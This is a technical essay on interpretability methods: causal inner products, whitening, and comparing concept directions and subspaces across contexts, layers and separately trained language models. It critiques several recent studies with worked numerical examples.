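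Golechha and colleagues also worry that steering both ways is impossible if opposite concepts are orthogonal. But adding the contrast $\ell_{\text{joy}} - \ell_{\text{sadness}}$ can still make joyful words more likely relative to sad ones, and subtracting it does the reverse. The male⇒female direction works the same way.

The reply doesn't explain why nonsense categories and random matrices produce the same plots. The published version of the paper on hierarchies partly addresses this with a control in which Park and colleagues shuffle the unembedding vectors, which gives each word the vector of some other word but keeps $\Sigma_U$ the same. The control tests whether a category has a vector, meaning a direction along which all its words have about the same score. By the calculation above, held-out words from a shuffled category should score about 0. Held-out words from real WordNet categories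 scored close to the predicted length, which is good evidence that the categories have vectors but isn't evidence about the angles between them.

In their conference slides, Park and colleagues also compare the cosines between real category vectors with those between shuffled ones. This comparison is more relevant to the angles, but shuffling does not remove every overlap. A broad category contains the words of its subcategories, so their vectors overlap even if the words are meaningless. In the example with letters, the cosine between "blegg" and "lant" is 0.58. Overlaps between categories that share no words are more informative, because shuffling should reduce them to chance level.

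Orthogonality between a parent category and the steps to its children is an especially weak test. If the parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the steps add up to zero, so their inner products with the parent's vector also add up to zero, for any child vectors and any inner product. Estimated parent vectors will not be exact averages, but inner products close to zero are still unsurprising.

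The reply therefore answers the objection about opposites, and the shuffled control answers the objection that any set of words has a category vector. Orthogonality remains weak evidence.

Other work supports the hierarchy itself. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* examines symmetric branches of WordNet in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. The principal components separate the broad branches first, then the finer ones, and large language models show the same pattern. Explaining the hierarchy by word co-occurrence does not require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal.

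### Real eigenvectors against random ones

Unlike the dot product, a causal inner product weights directions unequally, and its eigenvectors determine which directions receive which weight. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the eigenvectors matter. They compared the unembedding covariance $U\Lambda U^\top$, with eigenvectors in $U$ and eigenvalues in $\Lambda$, to a fake covariance $V\Lambda V^\top$, where $V$ is a random orthogonal matrix. The fake covariance is exactly as uneven as the real one but assigns the weights to random directions.

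Their task was to carry concept directions from one language to another. The standard tool is Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation $Q$ that best maps one set of points onto another. Their variant whitens the source vector, rotates it and undoes the whitening on the target side:

$$v_{\text{tgt}} = \Sigma_{\text{tgt}}^{1/2}\,Q^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{src}}^{-1/2}\,v_{\text{src}} .$$

They ran this on 17 models and four language pairs, 68 combinations in all, and repeated it with five random seeds.

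| Covariance | Share of comparisons in which it beat plain Procrustes | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real eigenvectors | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference between the two versions is well within noise ($p = 0.95$). Restricting the test to the three pairs without English gave a similar result, 49.2% against 50.9%. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions and not from the causal eigenvectors. But both versions win about half the time, so whitening barely helps on this task, and the result is weak evidence about which kind of whitening is better.

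Acharya and colleagues also weight displacements in the reverse of the way the theory requires. They carry differences of activations between languages and multiply them by $\Sigma_U^{-1/2}$, but the theory weights displacements by $\Sigma_U$, so the factor should be $\Sigma_U^{1/2}$. If the unembedding vectors have 100 times as much variance along one direction as along another, a displacement along the first direction should count 100 times as much in squared length as an equal displacement along the second, but in their test it counts one hundredth as much. In the models they used, the largest variance is between 2,600 and 284,000 times the smallest.

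They also added a ridge of 0.1 to every variance. If most variances are much smaller than 0.1, the real and fake covariances are both close to multiples of the identity matrix, and all the methods give nearly the same answer, which would also produce a null result.

The experiment is therefore evidence against one method of translating concept directions. It doesn't test whether the unembedding directions of separable concepts are orthogonal under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$, or whether $\Sigma_U$ is a good inner product for displacements. The theory also doesn't imply that whitening should help Procrustes alignment. The random-eigenvector control is still a good idea and would be worth repeating, with the correct weighting, to test something the theory does imply.

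### Concept directions in the unembedding spectrum

The null result led Acharya and colleagues to ask where concept directions lie relative to the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_U$. For each of 27 concepts, mostly from the word pairs of Park and colleagues, they computed the mean difference in final-layer activations. They then went through the eigenvectors from most to least variance, comparing the cumulative share of the concept vector's squared length with the cumulative share of variance. The Gini deviation summarises this comparison, and is negative if the vector lies mostly in low-variance directions and positive if it lies mostly in high-variance ones.

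| Vectors | Mean Gini deviation |
|---|---|
| Mean activation differences for concepts (17 models) | −0.28 |
| Random directions (same models) | about −0.20 |
| Unembedding differences for concepts (11 models) | +0.09 |
| Unembedding differences for random token pairs (4 models) | about −0.10 |

The mean activation differences had a negative value in all 17 models, but a random direction would show most of this effect too. It spreads its length evenly over all eigenvectors, so the few that hold most of the variance account for little of its length. Concept directions lay further into the low-variance part than random directions in 13 of the 17 models, by 0.08 on average.

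Even this result depends heavily on one family of models. Nine of the 17 models are versions of Qwen, and all nine show the effect. Four of the other eight also show it, but Mistral-7B, OLMoE and two Llama models don't. Acharya and colleagues also offer negative values for probe weights as independent support. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, the probes averaged −0.185 and random directions −0.175, so the probes add little evidence.

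The contrast with the unembedding vectors is clearer. In all four models with a random baseline, the unembedding differences for concepts lay in higher-variance directions than those between random tokens. Acharya and colleagues interpret the two results as a rotation, in which the model moves concepts from high-variance to low-variance directions as it processes text.

The causal theory predicts this kind of contrast, because multiplying a readout by $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ to get the displacement shrinks the high-variance components most. In the four-word vocabulary of the previous section, the high-variance coordinate accounts for 90% of the squared length of the readout $(3, 1)$ but only 10% for the steering direction $(\tfrac13, 1)$. The finding is therefore compatible with the inner product that the first half of the study appeared to reject. It is only weak confirmation, because a mean difference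 can also include changes in other concepts correlated with the one of interest.

Their steering experiments suggest the same thing. They split each concept direction into the part along the top 10% of eigenvectors (high variance) and the part along the bottom 10% (low variance), and added each part to the activations at four layers in the second half of the model. At moderate strengths, the high-variance part worsened predictions on ordinary text more than the low-variance part did in four of five models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 4.8% with the high-variance part and 1.8% with the low-variance part. This is expected, because high-variance displacements change token scores a lot and are therefore long under $\Sigma_U$. But Acharya and colleagues ran the experiment before choosing which range of strengths to count, and only 13 of 30 settings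 fell inside it.

If concept directions avoid high-variance directions, large coordinates should distort the Euclidean angles between them less often. This is only mildly reassuring, because the variance here is that of the unembedding vectors, and activations may vary most along other directions.

### A dictionary that needed whitening

The strongest positive evidence for whitening comes from training a sparse autoencoder, not from measuring angles. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector as a sum of only a few of them. In the version Muchane, Richardson and colleagues trained for *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each broad feature has its own small set of narrower features, which can be active only when the broad one is. The design follows the theory of hierarchical concepts,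 and Park and Veitch are co-authors of the paper.

In a small-scale test, they applied it to the unembedding vectors of the 186,032 Gemma-2-2B tokens that remained after discarding rare and meaningless ones. They whitened the vectors with $\Sigma_U^{-1/2}$ and learned 2,048 broad features with 32 narrower ones each. The results were often easy to interpret. For example, the word "Queen" activated a broad feature for words such as "King" and "king", a narrower feature under it for "crown" and related words, and another broad feature for words such as "lady" and "woman".

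Without whitening, the features were completely different and had no coherent meaning. Whitening a random matrix can make its vectors nearly orthogonal, but it would not group "king" with "crown", so the groups must come from the trained vectors.

But the experiment doesn't show why whitening helps. The autoencoder minimises the squared Euclidean error of its reconstructions, so without whitening a few high-variance directions can dominate the training loss. Any method that evens out the variance might therefore help, whether or not it makes separable concepts orthogonal. Whitening also changes the scale of the vectors, and suitable penalties and learning rates depend on that scale. Muchane and colleagues did not tune these settings for each condition. They judged the features from examples and reported no scores for the comparison.

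Whitening may be important for unembedding vectors but unnecessary for activations. In their main experiments, they trained the same architecture on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, scaling each vector to length one instead of whitening. It also learned clear hierarchies, such as a feature for marriage with narrower features for divorce and engagement.

### Twenty-eight language contrasts

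*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma et al., 2026) is the most detailed recent application of the causal inner product. It covers four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each of the 28 language pairs gives a contrast, such as English⇒French, estimated from translated pairs of single-token words.

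Under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$, most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can produce this by itself, so they concentrate on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with the direction for capitalisation, as they did in LLaMA-2. Similarly, when they scored text, the direction for Italian⇒Portuguese partly separated French passages from Spanish ones, although it involves neither language.

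A simple model helps to separate what is informative here from what isn't. Suppose that each language corresponds to a single point in whitened space. For any four points,

$$(b - a)^\top (d - c) = \tfrac12\left(\|a - d\|^2 + \|b - c\|^2 - \|a - c\|^2 - \|b - d\|^2\right).$$

If all eight points are equally far apart, this is zero for the 210 of 378 pairs of contrasts that have no language in common. The other 168 pairs share a language and are at 60° to each other. The heatmap's pattern, with entries near zero except where contrasts share a language, therefore requires no linguistic structure beyond the languages being distinct. The overlap of English⇒French with French⇒German in LLaMA-2 can arise the same way.

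Contrasts that share no language can have a nonzero cosine when the distances between languages differ. Suppose the squared distance is 2 between languages of different families and 1.5 between languages of the same family. The contrasts French⇒German and Spanish⇒Dutch then have a cosine of 0.25, because both go from a Romance language to a Germanic one. Whitening alone uses no information about which languages are related, so overlaps of this kind must come from the vectors or the word lists.

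Related languages share many spellings, and a Spanish word and a Portuguese word that are the same token have the same vector. Some of the measured similarity between languages may therefore come from tokens that their word lists share. Marinov and colleagues recognise that surface features such as spelling and tokenisation can cause overlap. Examining which pairs deviate from 90°, as they do, is still sounder than counting how many are close to it.

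They also find that the languages of each family form a simplex nearly orthogonal to the family's direction. As with the animal categories, this is weaker evidence because four points almost always form a tetrahedron, and the differences between members of a group tend to be nearly perpendicular to the group's average in whitened space.

### A control for created orthogonality

The best control would be to shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens and repeat the whole measurement with the original word lists. Shuffling leaves $\Sigma_U$, the number of dimensions and the overlaps between the lists unchanged, and removes only the connection between each word and its vector. Any orthogonality that remains after shuffling comes from whitening and high dimension, while any overlap between subspaces that disappears must have come from the model.

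For the language contrasts, the overlap between French⇒German and Spanish⇒Dutch should fall to chance after shuffling, unless the lists share tokens. For the concepts that Park and colleagues tested in LLaMA-2, one would label pairs as separable or related before looking at any angles, then report how much better the cosines distinguish the two groups with real vectors than with shuffled ones. The dot product should go through the same test, since the real vectors might distinguish the groups equally well without whitening.

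Replacing the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ with random ones tests instead whether $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ is better than another inner product with the same eigenvalues. Counting near-zero cosines would be an unfair comparison, because $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ gives the smallest average overlap over the vocabulary by algebra and would score best even after shuffling.

A fairer test would use the theory's prediction that $\Sigma_U^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ points along the displacement for the concept $W$. One would compute this vector with the real eigenvectors, with random ones and with no weighting, and see which version comes closest to a displacement measured from final-layer activations on prompts that hold other concepts fixed. Acharya and colleagues have computed unembedding differences and mean activation differences for the same word pairs, so a first version would need little new data.

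## How can subspaces from different layers or contexts be compared?

Two subspaces from the same layer and dataset share a covariance, so one inner product $G$ applies to both. The covariance varies with the inputs and the layer, so subspaces from different contexts or layers have no single obvious $G$. Which covariance to use across contexts depends on the question. Across layers, whitening each layer by its own covariance does not determine the angle unless something also links the two layers.

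### Two subspaces measured in two contexts

Suppose activations have covariance $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$ in context A, say legal documents, and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$ in context B, say chat messages. The table gives the angle between the lines through the vectors $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (3, -1)$ from the earlier examples, using $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the inner product if they are displacement directions and $\Sigma$ if they are readout directions. The pooled rows mix equal numbers of inputs from both contexts.

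| Inputs behind the covariance | Covariance | Displacements | Readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$ | 90° | 12.7° |
| Context B | $\mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$ | 12.7° | 90° |
| Pooled, equal context means | $\mathrm{diag}(5, 5)$ | 36.9° | 36.9° |
| Pooled, means 8 apart on the first coordinate | $\mathrm{diag}(21, 5)$ | 68.7° | 18.5° |

All of these angles are correct, but they measure different things. With the covariance of context A, the angle between two readouts shows whether their scores rise and fall together on legal documents. The angle between two displacements shows whether the best detectors of the two concepts would agree there. To predict how a probe will do on new data, one should use the covariance of that data, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* and Ying and colleagues did.

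The pooled covariance suits a detector that must work on a mixture of both contexts. It includes the gap between the context means, which adds 16 to the variance of the first coordinate in the last row. This gap affects angles in the same way as the gap between classes in a total covariance. Subtracting each context's own mean before pooling removes this effect, and the angle is again 36.9°.

### One concept in two contexts

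A concept can also have a different direction in each context. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the difference of means between true and false statements, first with prompts that told the model to be honest, then with prompts that told it to lie. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers, then orthogonal, and nearly opposite in the later ones. The same reversal appeared when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

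The cosines between the honest and lying truth directions were Euclidean at every layer. Exactly opposite vectors are opposite under every inner product, so the reversal in late layers should be fairly robust if the cosine is close enough to −1. The layer at which the directions pass through 90° is much less certain, because a different $G$ could move it. We can test the reversal without an inner product by training a probe on the honest activations and applying it to the lying ones. If the probe scores false statements higher than true ones, the concept has reversed along the probe's direction.

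### One inner product for both layers

Transformer layers add to the residual stream without changing its coordinates, so we can directly measure the angle between a vector from layer 10 and a vector from layer 20, as long as we use the same $G$ for both. This angle measures how much a concept's direction changes between the layers, which matters if, for example, we want to reuse a steering vector at another layer.

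*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) did this with the dot product for 17 concepts in 29 base models. For each concept and model, Henry found a range of layers around a peak in the separation between texts with and without the concept, then compared the difference of means at the start and end of the range. The average absolute cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% of the 493 pairs were below 0.5. With estimation noise alone, the cosine would have been about 0.970. Because he takes absolute values, a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged, so this measure could miss a reversal like the one Yang and colleagues found.

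*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports similar drift in steering directions. In four models, the absolute cosine between a concept's directions two layers apart was about 0.5, and it fell almost to chance at eight layers. One direction, for a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even 14 to 16 layers apart. To compare two different concepts, the paper computes the cosine between their directions at each layer and averages across layers, which cancels any rotation that the two directions share.

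Euclidean drift doesn't always mean that a concept has moved in an interesting sense. If a displacement is $(1, 1)$ at one layer and a later layer only makes the first coordinate ten times as large, the displacement becomes $(10, 1)$, a rotation of 39°. Using a single covariance for both layers doesn't solve this problem. Pooling also adds another, because a layer with much longer activations will dominate the pooled covariance unless we first rescale the layers to the same total variance.

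### Whitening each layer separately

Whitening each layer by its own covariance and then taking the dot product works in the last example, but it has a serious flaw in general. In the example, if the covariances are $I$ and $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns $(10, 1)$ back into $(1, 1)$.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that every matrix $W$ that whitens a covariance $\Sigma$ has the form

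$$W = Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where $Q$ can be any orthogonal matrix, that is, any rotation or reflection. Within one layer, $Q$ cancels out of every angle, as it does for any two factors of the same $G$. With two layers there are two such matrices, and the dot product becomes

$$(W_1 u)^\top (W_2 v) = u^\top \Sigma_1^{-1/2}\, Q_1^\top Q_2\, \Sigma_2^{-1/2} v .$$

The product $Q_1^\top Q_2$ does not cancel. It depends on which whitening method the researcher's software happens to use.

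Suppose that a concept has the displacement $(3, 1)$ at both layers and that the covariances are

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ both have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, but the axes of $\Sigma_2$ are at 45° to those of $\Sigma_1$. Every method in the table maps the displacement at the first layer to $(1.5, 1)$.

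| Whitening method | Displacement at the second layer becomes | Angle between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ | $(2, 0)$ | 33.7° |
| Principal components | $(1.41, 1.41)$ | 11.3° |
| Principal components, one sign flipped | $(1.41, -1.41)$ | 78.7° |
| Cholesky factor of $\Sigma^{-1}$ | $(1.90, 0.63)$ | 15.3° |
| Cholesky factor of $\Sigma$, inverted | $(1.90, -0.63)$ | 52.1° |

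The vectors are identical, so the Euclidean angle between them is 0°. Within the second layer, all five methods agree. For example, they all make $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ perpendicular.

The methods differ in how they orient the whitened space. Principal-component whitening first rotates the activations onto their principal axes, so it matches the highest-variance direction of one layer with that of the other, whatever those directions represent. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, and Kessy and colleagues note that different software often returns different signs. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix, so its result depends on the order of the coordinates. Symmetric whitening, also called ZCA, changes the activations least in squared distance. It is the most defensible choice within one residual stream, because rotating the whole stream doesn't change the angles it gives. It still assumes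 that the two layers' coordinates correspond after whitening, which may be false.

Whitening, which Cain describes as a choice of coordinates that fixes the metric of a representation space, determines angles within that space but not its orientation relative to another space. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem when they whitened each layer by its own covariance, because they compared only directions from the same layer. In their smaller model, the cosine between the reasoning and safety directions fell from 0.47 at layer 0 to −0.16 at layer 24. Each value is well defined for a given covariance estimate, but the trend reflects changes in both the directions and the covariance.

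### Fixing the rotation with paired inputs

Covariances alone cannot determine the missing rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves this for separately trained encoders in an idealised setting. Whitened embeddings remain whitened under any rotation, so the means and covariances of unpaired data are the same for every rotation. If the encoders agree up to a rotation, Procrustes alignment can find it in $k$ dimensions from $k$ paired inputs in general position.

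*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this approach to transfer steering vectors between language models. It whitens each model by its own covariance, shrunk towards an isotropic one, and fits the rotation on paired words. Compared with a rotation fitted without whitening, this raised a rank correlation for steering side effects from 0.72 to 0.77 at 87% of the model's depth and from 0.78 to 0.84 at 53%. These gains are moderate, but Acharya and colleagues, who whitened by the unembedding covariance instead, reported a null result.

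### Correlating scores across layers

For two layers of one model, paired inputs are free, because every input passes through both layers. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the activations of the same input at the two layers, and let $\Sigma_{12}$ be their cross-covariance, which records how each coordinate of $h_1$ varies with each coordinate of $h_2$. The correlation between the best detector of $u$ at the first layer and the best detector of $v$ at the second is

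$$\frac{(W_1 u)^\top K\,(W_2 v)}{\|W_1 u\|\,\|W_2 v\|}, \qquad K = W_1\,\Sigma_{12}\,W_2^\top .$$

Choosing a different whitening multiplies $K$ and the displacements by the same orthogonal matrices, which cancel. Separate whitening followed by a dot product omits $K$, which is equivalent to setting it to the identity.

If the later activation in the example is the earlier one rotated by 45°, the detectors for $(3, 1)$ at the two layers have a correlation of 0.20, or an angle of 78.7°. If the model also flips the sign of the second coordinate before the rotation, the correlation is 0.98 and the angle is 11.3°. Both maps produce exactly the covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, so only the cross-covariance distinguishes them.

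For subspaces, the same calculation gives canonical correlations between two sets of scores from different layers. These correlations stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates at either layer, so they don't show where in the residual stream a concept lies. Suppose a model stores a concept in coordinate 1 at layer 10, then copies it to coordinate 2 and erases the original by layer 20. The scores at the two layers have a correlation of 1, although the two directions are perpendicular under the dot product. An attention head that reads only coordinate 1 would pick up the concept at layer 10 but not at layer 20.

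A high correlation between nearby layers is unsurprising, because the residual stream carries most information forward whether or not later layers use it. A drop in correlation is more informative, because it suggests that a layer has changed or removed the information.

### SVCCA and its critics

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) popularized the idea, though it compared whole layers rather than concept subspaces. The method keeps enough principal directions of each layer to explain 99% of the variance, then averages the canonical correlations between the subspaces they span. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues used it mainly on image classifiers and found that layers near the input settle into their final form earlier in training than layers near the output.

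The truncation removes low-variance directions that Raghu and colleagues considered mostly noise, but it makes the method no longer exactly invariant. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that unequal rescaling changes which directions hold the top 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when layers that only rescale their input were not quite perfectly similar to the layer before.

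Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raised two more fundamental objections. They proved that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also argued that the scale of a direction carries information, since networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components. Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is unaffected by rotations and uniform rescaling but depends on the relative variance of directions. The first objection matters little for a few concept scores measured on thousands of inputs, but the second still applies to concept subspaces. Canonical correlation treats strongly and weakly represented concepts alike if their scores are equally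 reliable.

### Anchors for separately trained models

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, avoid the rotation problem in a different way. A relative representation describes an input by its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, and not by its own coordinates. Two models can then be compared through these lists of similarities, even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions. The original method picks anchors at random and uses the Euclidean cosine. Svendsen and colleagues instead learn each anchor as a weighted average of inputs and measure its similarity to an embedding $x$ by

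$$s(x, a) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu),$$

where each model uses its own mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Both vectors in the formula come from the same model, so the rotation cancels before any comparison between models takes place.

They tested this on 3,300 template sentences with GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Gemma-3-1B. For each sentence, they searched for the nearest relative representation in another model and checked whether it belonged to the same sentence. It did in 82 to 96% of cases with the new method, compared with 0.3 to 10% with random anchors and cosines. They also trained classifiers on one image encoder and applied them to another without retraining. F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy, rose from 53–82 to 78–92, close to those of classifiers trained directly on each encoder.

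With random anchors, the whitened inner product improved retrieval but often led to less accurate classifiers than the cosine did. The large gains in accuracy required combining the whitened inner product with learned anchors.

The similarity is exactly invariant under any invertible linear map and shift, but only when computed with the true sample covariance. In their experiments, Svendsen and colleagues mixed in 15% of an isotropic covariance for stability, which gave every direction at least 15% of the average variance and made the invariance approximate.

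The method extends easily to concept directions, though it was not designed for them. If we replace $x - \mu$ with a displacement $u$, the similarity $u^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)$ is the score that the best detector of $u$ gives to the anchor $a$. With ordinary inputs as anchors, correlating the lists of similarities from two layers is therefore the same as correlating the two detectors' scores on those inputs.

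### Tracking concepts with two measures

No published study seems to follow one concept direction through the layers under both the dot product and a covariance-weighted inner product, but two from 2026 come close. One of them, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compares the subspace for a model's calibration with the subspace for the confidence it expresses in words at each layer. The mean principal angle ranged from 76.0° to 79.6°, compared with 79.1° for random subspaces. The largest canonical correlation at any layer was 0.40. The paper concludes that the concepts share almost nothing, but a correlation of 0.40 is an angle of about 66°, so the two measures don't agree quite as well as that conclusion suggests.

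Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, compared layers of Llama-3.1 70B as it matched words to descriptions of everyday objects. The Euclidean overlap between the top principal components of different layers was low up to about layers 36 to 40 and high afterwards. For the middle and late layers, they then used generalised canonical correlation, which finds one set of scores that many layers share. The scores from different layers matched almost perfectly, but the directions that produced them changed gradually from layer to layer. We would expect this pattern if the layers encode the same information along different directions.

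The near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Xu and colleagues' database has 1,854 objects, while the model's activations have 8,192 coordinates. A theorem of Kornblith and colleagues implies that canonical correlation on the full activations would find perfect agreement between any layers with more coordinates than objects, unless dimensionality reduction or a regularization penalty limits it. Xu and colleagues chose the number of shared dimensions with a permutation test, and their interventions on the subspace are better evidence that the model uses it.

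Henry's 493 pairs of directions would be good data for testing both measures on single concepts. A low cosine with a high correlation between scores would mean that the concept had moved to a different direction, while low values of both would mean that the later direction detects something different.
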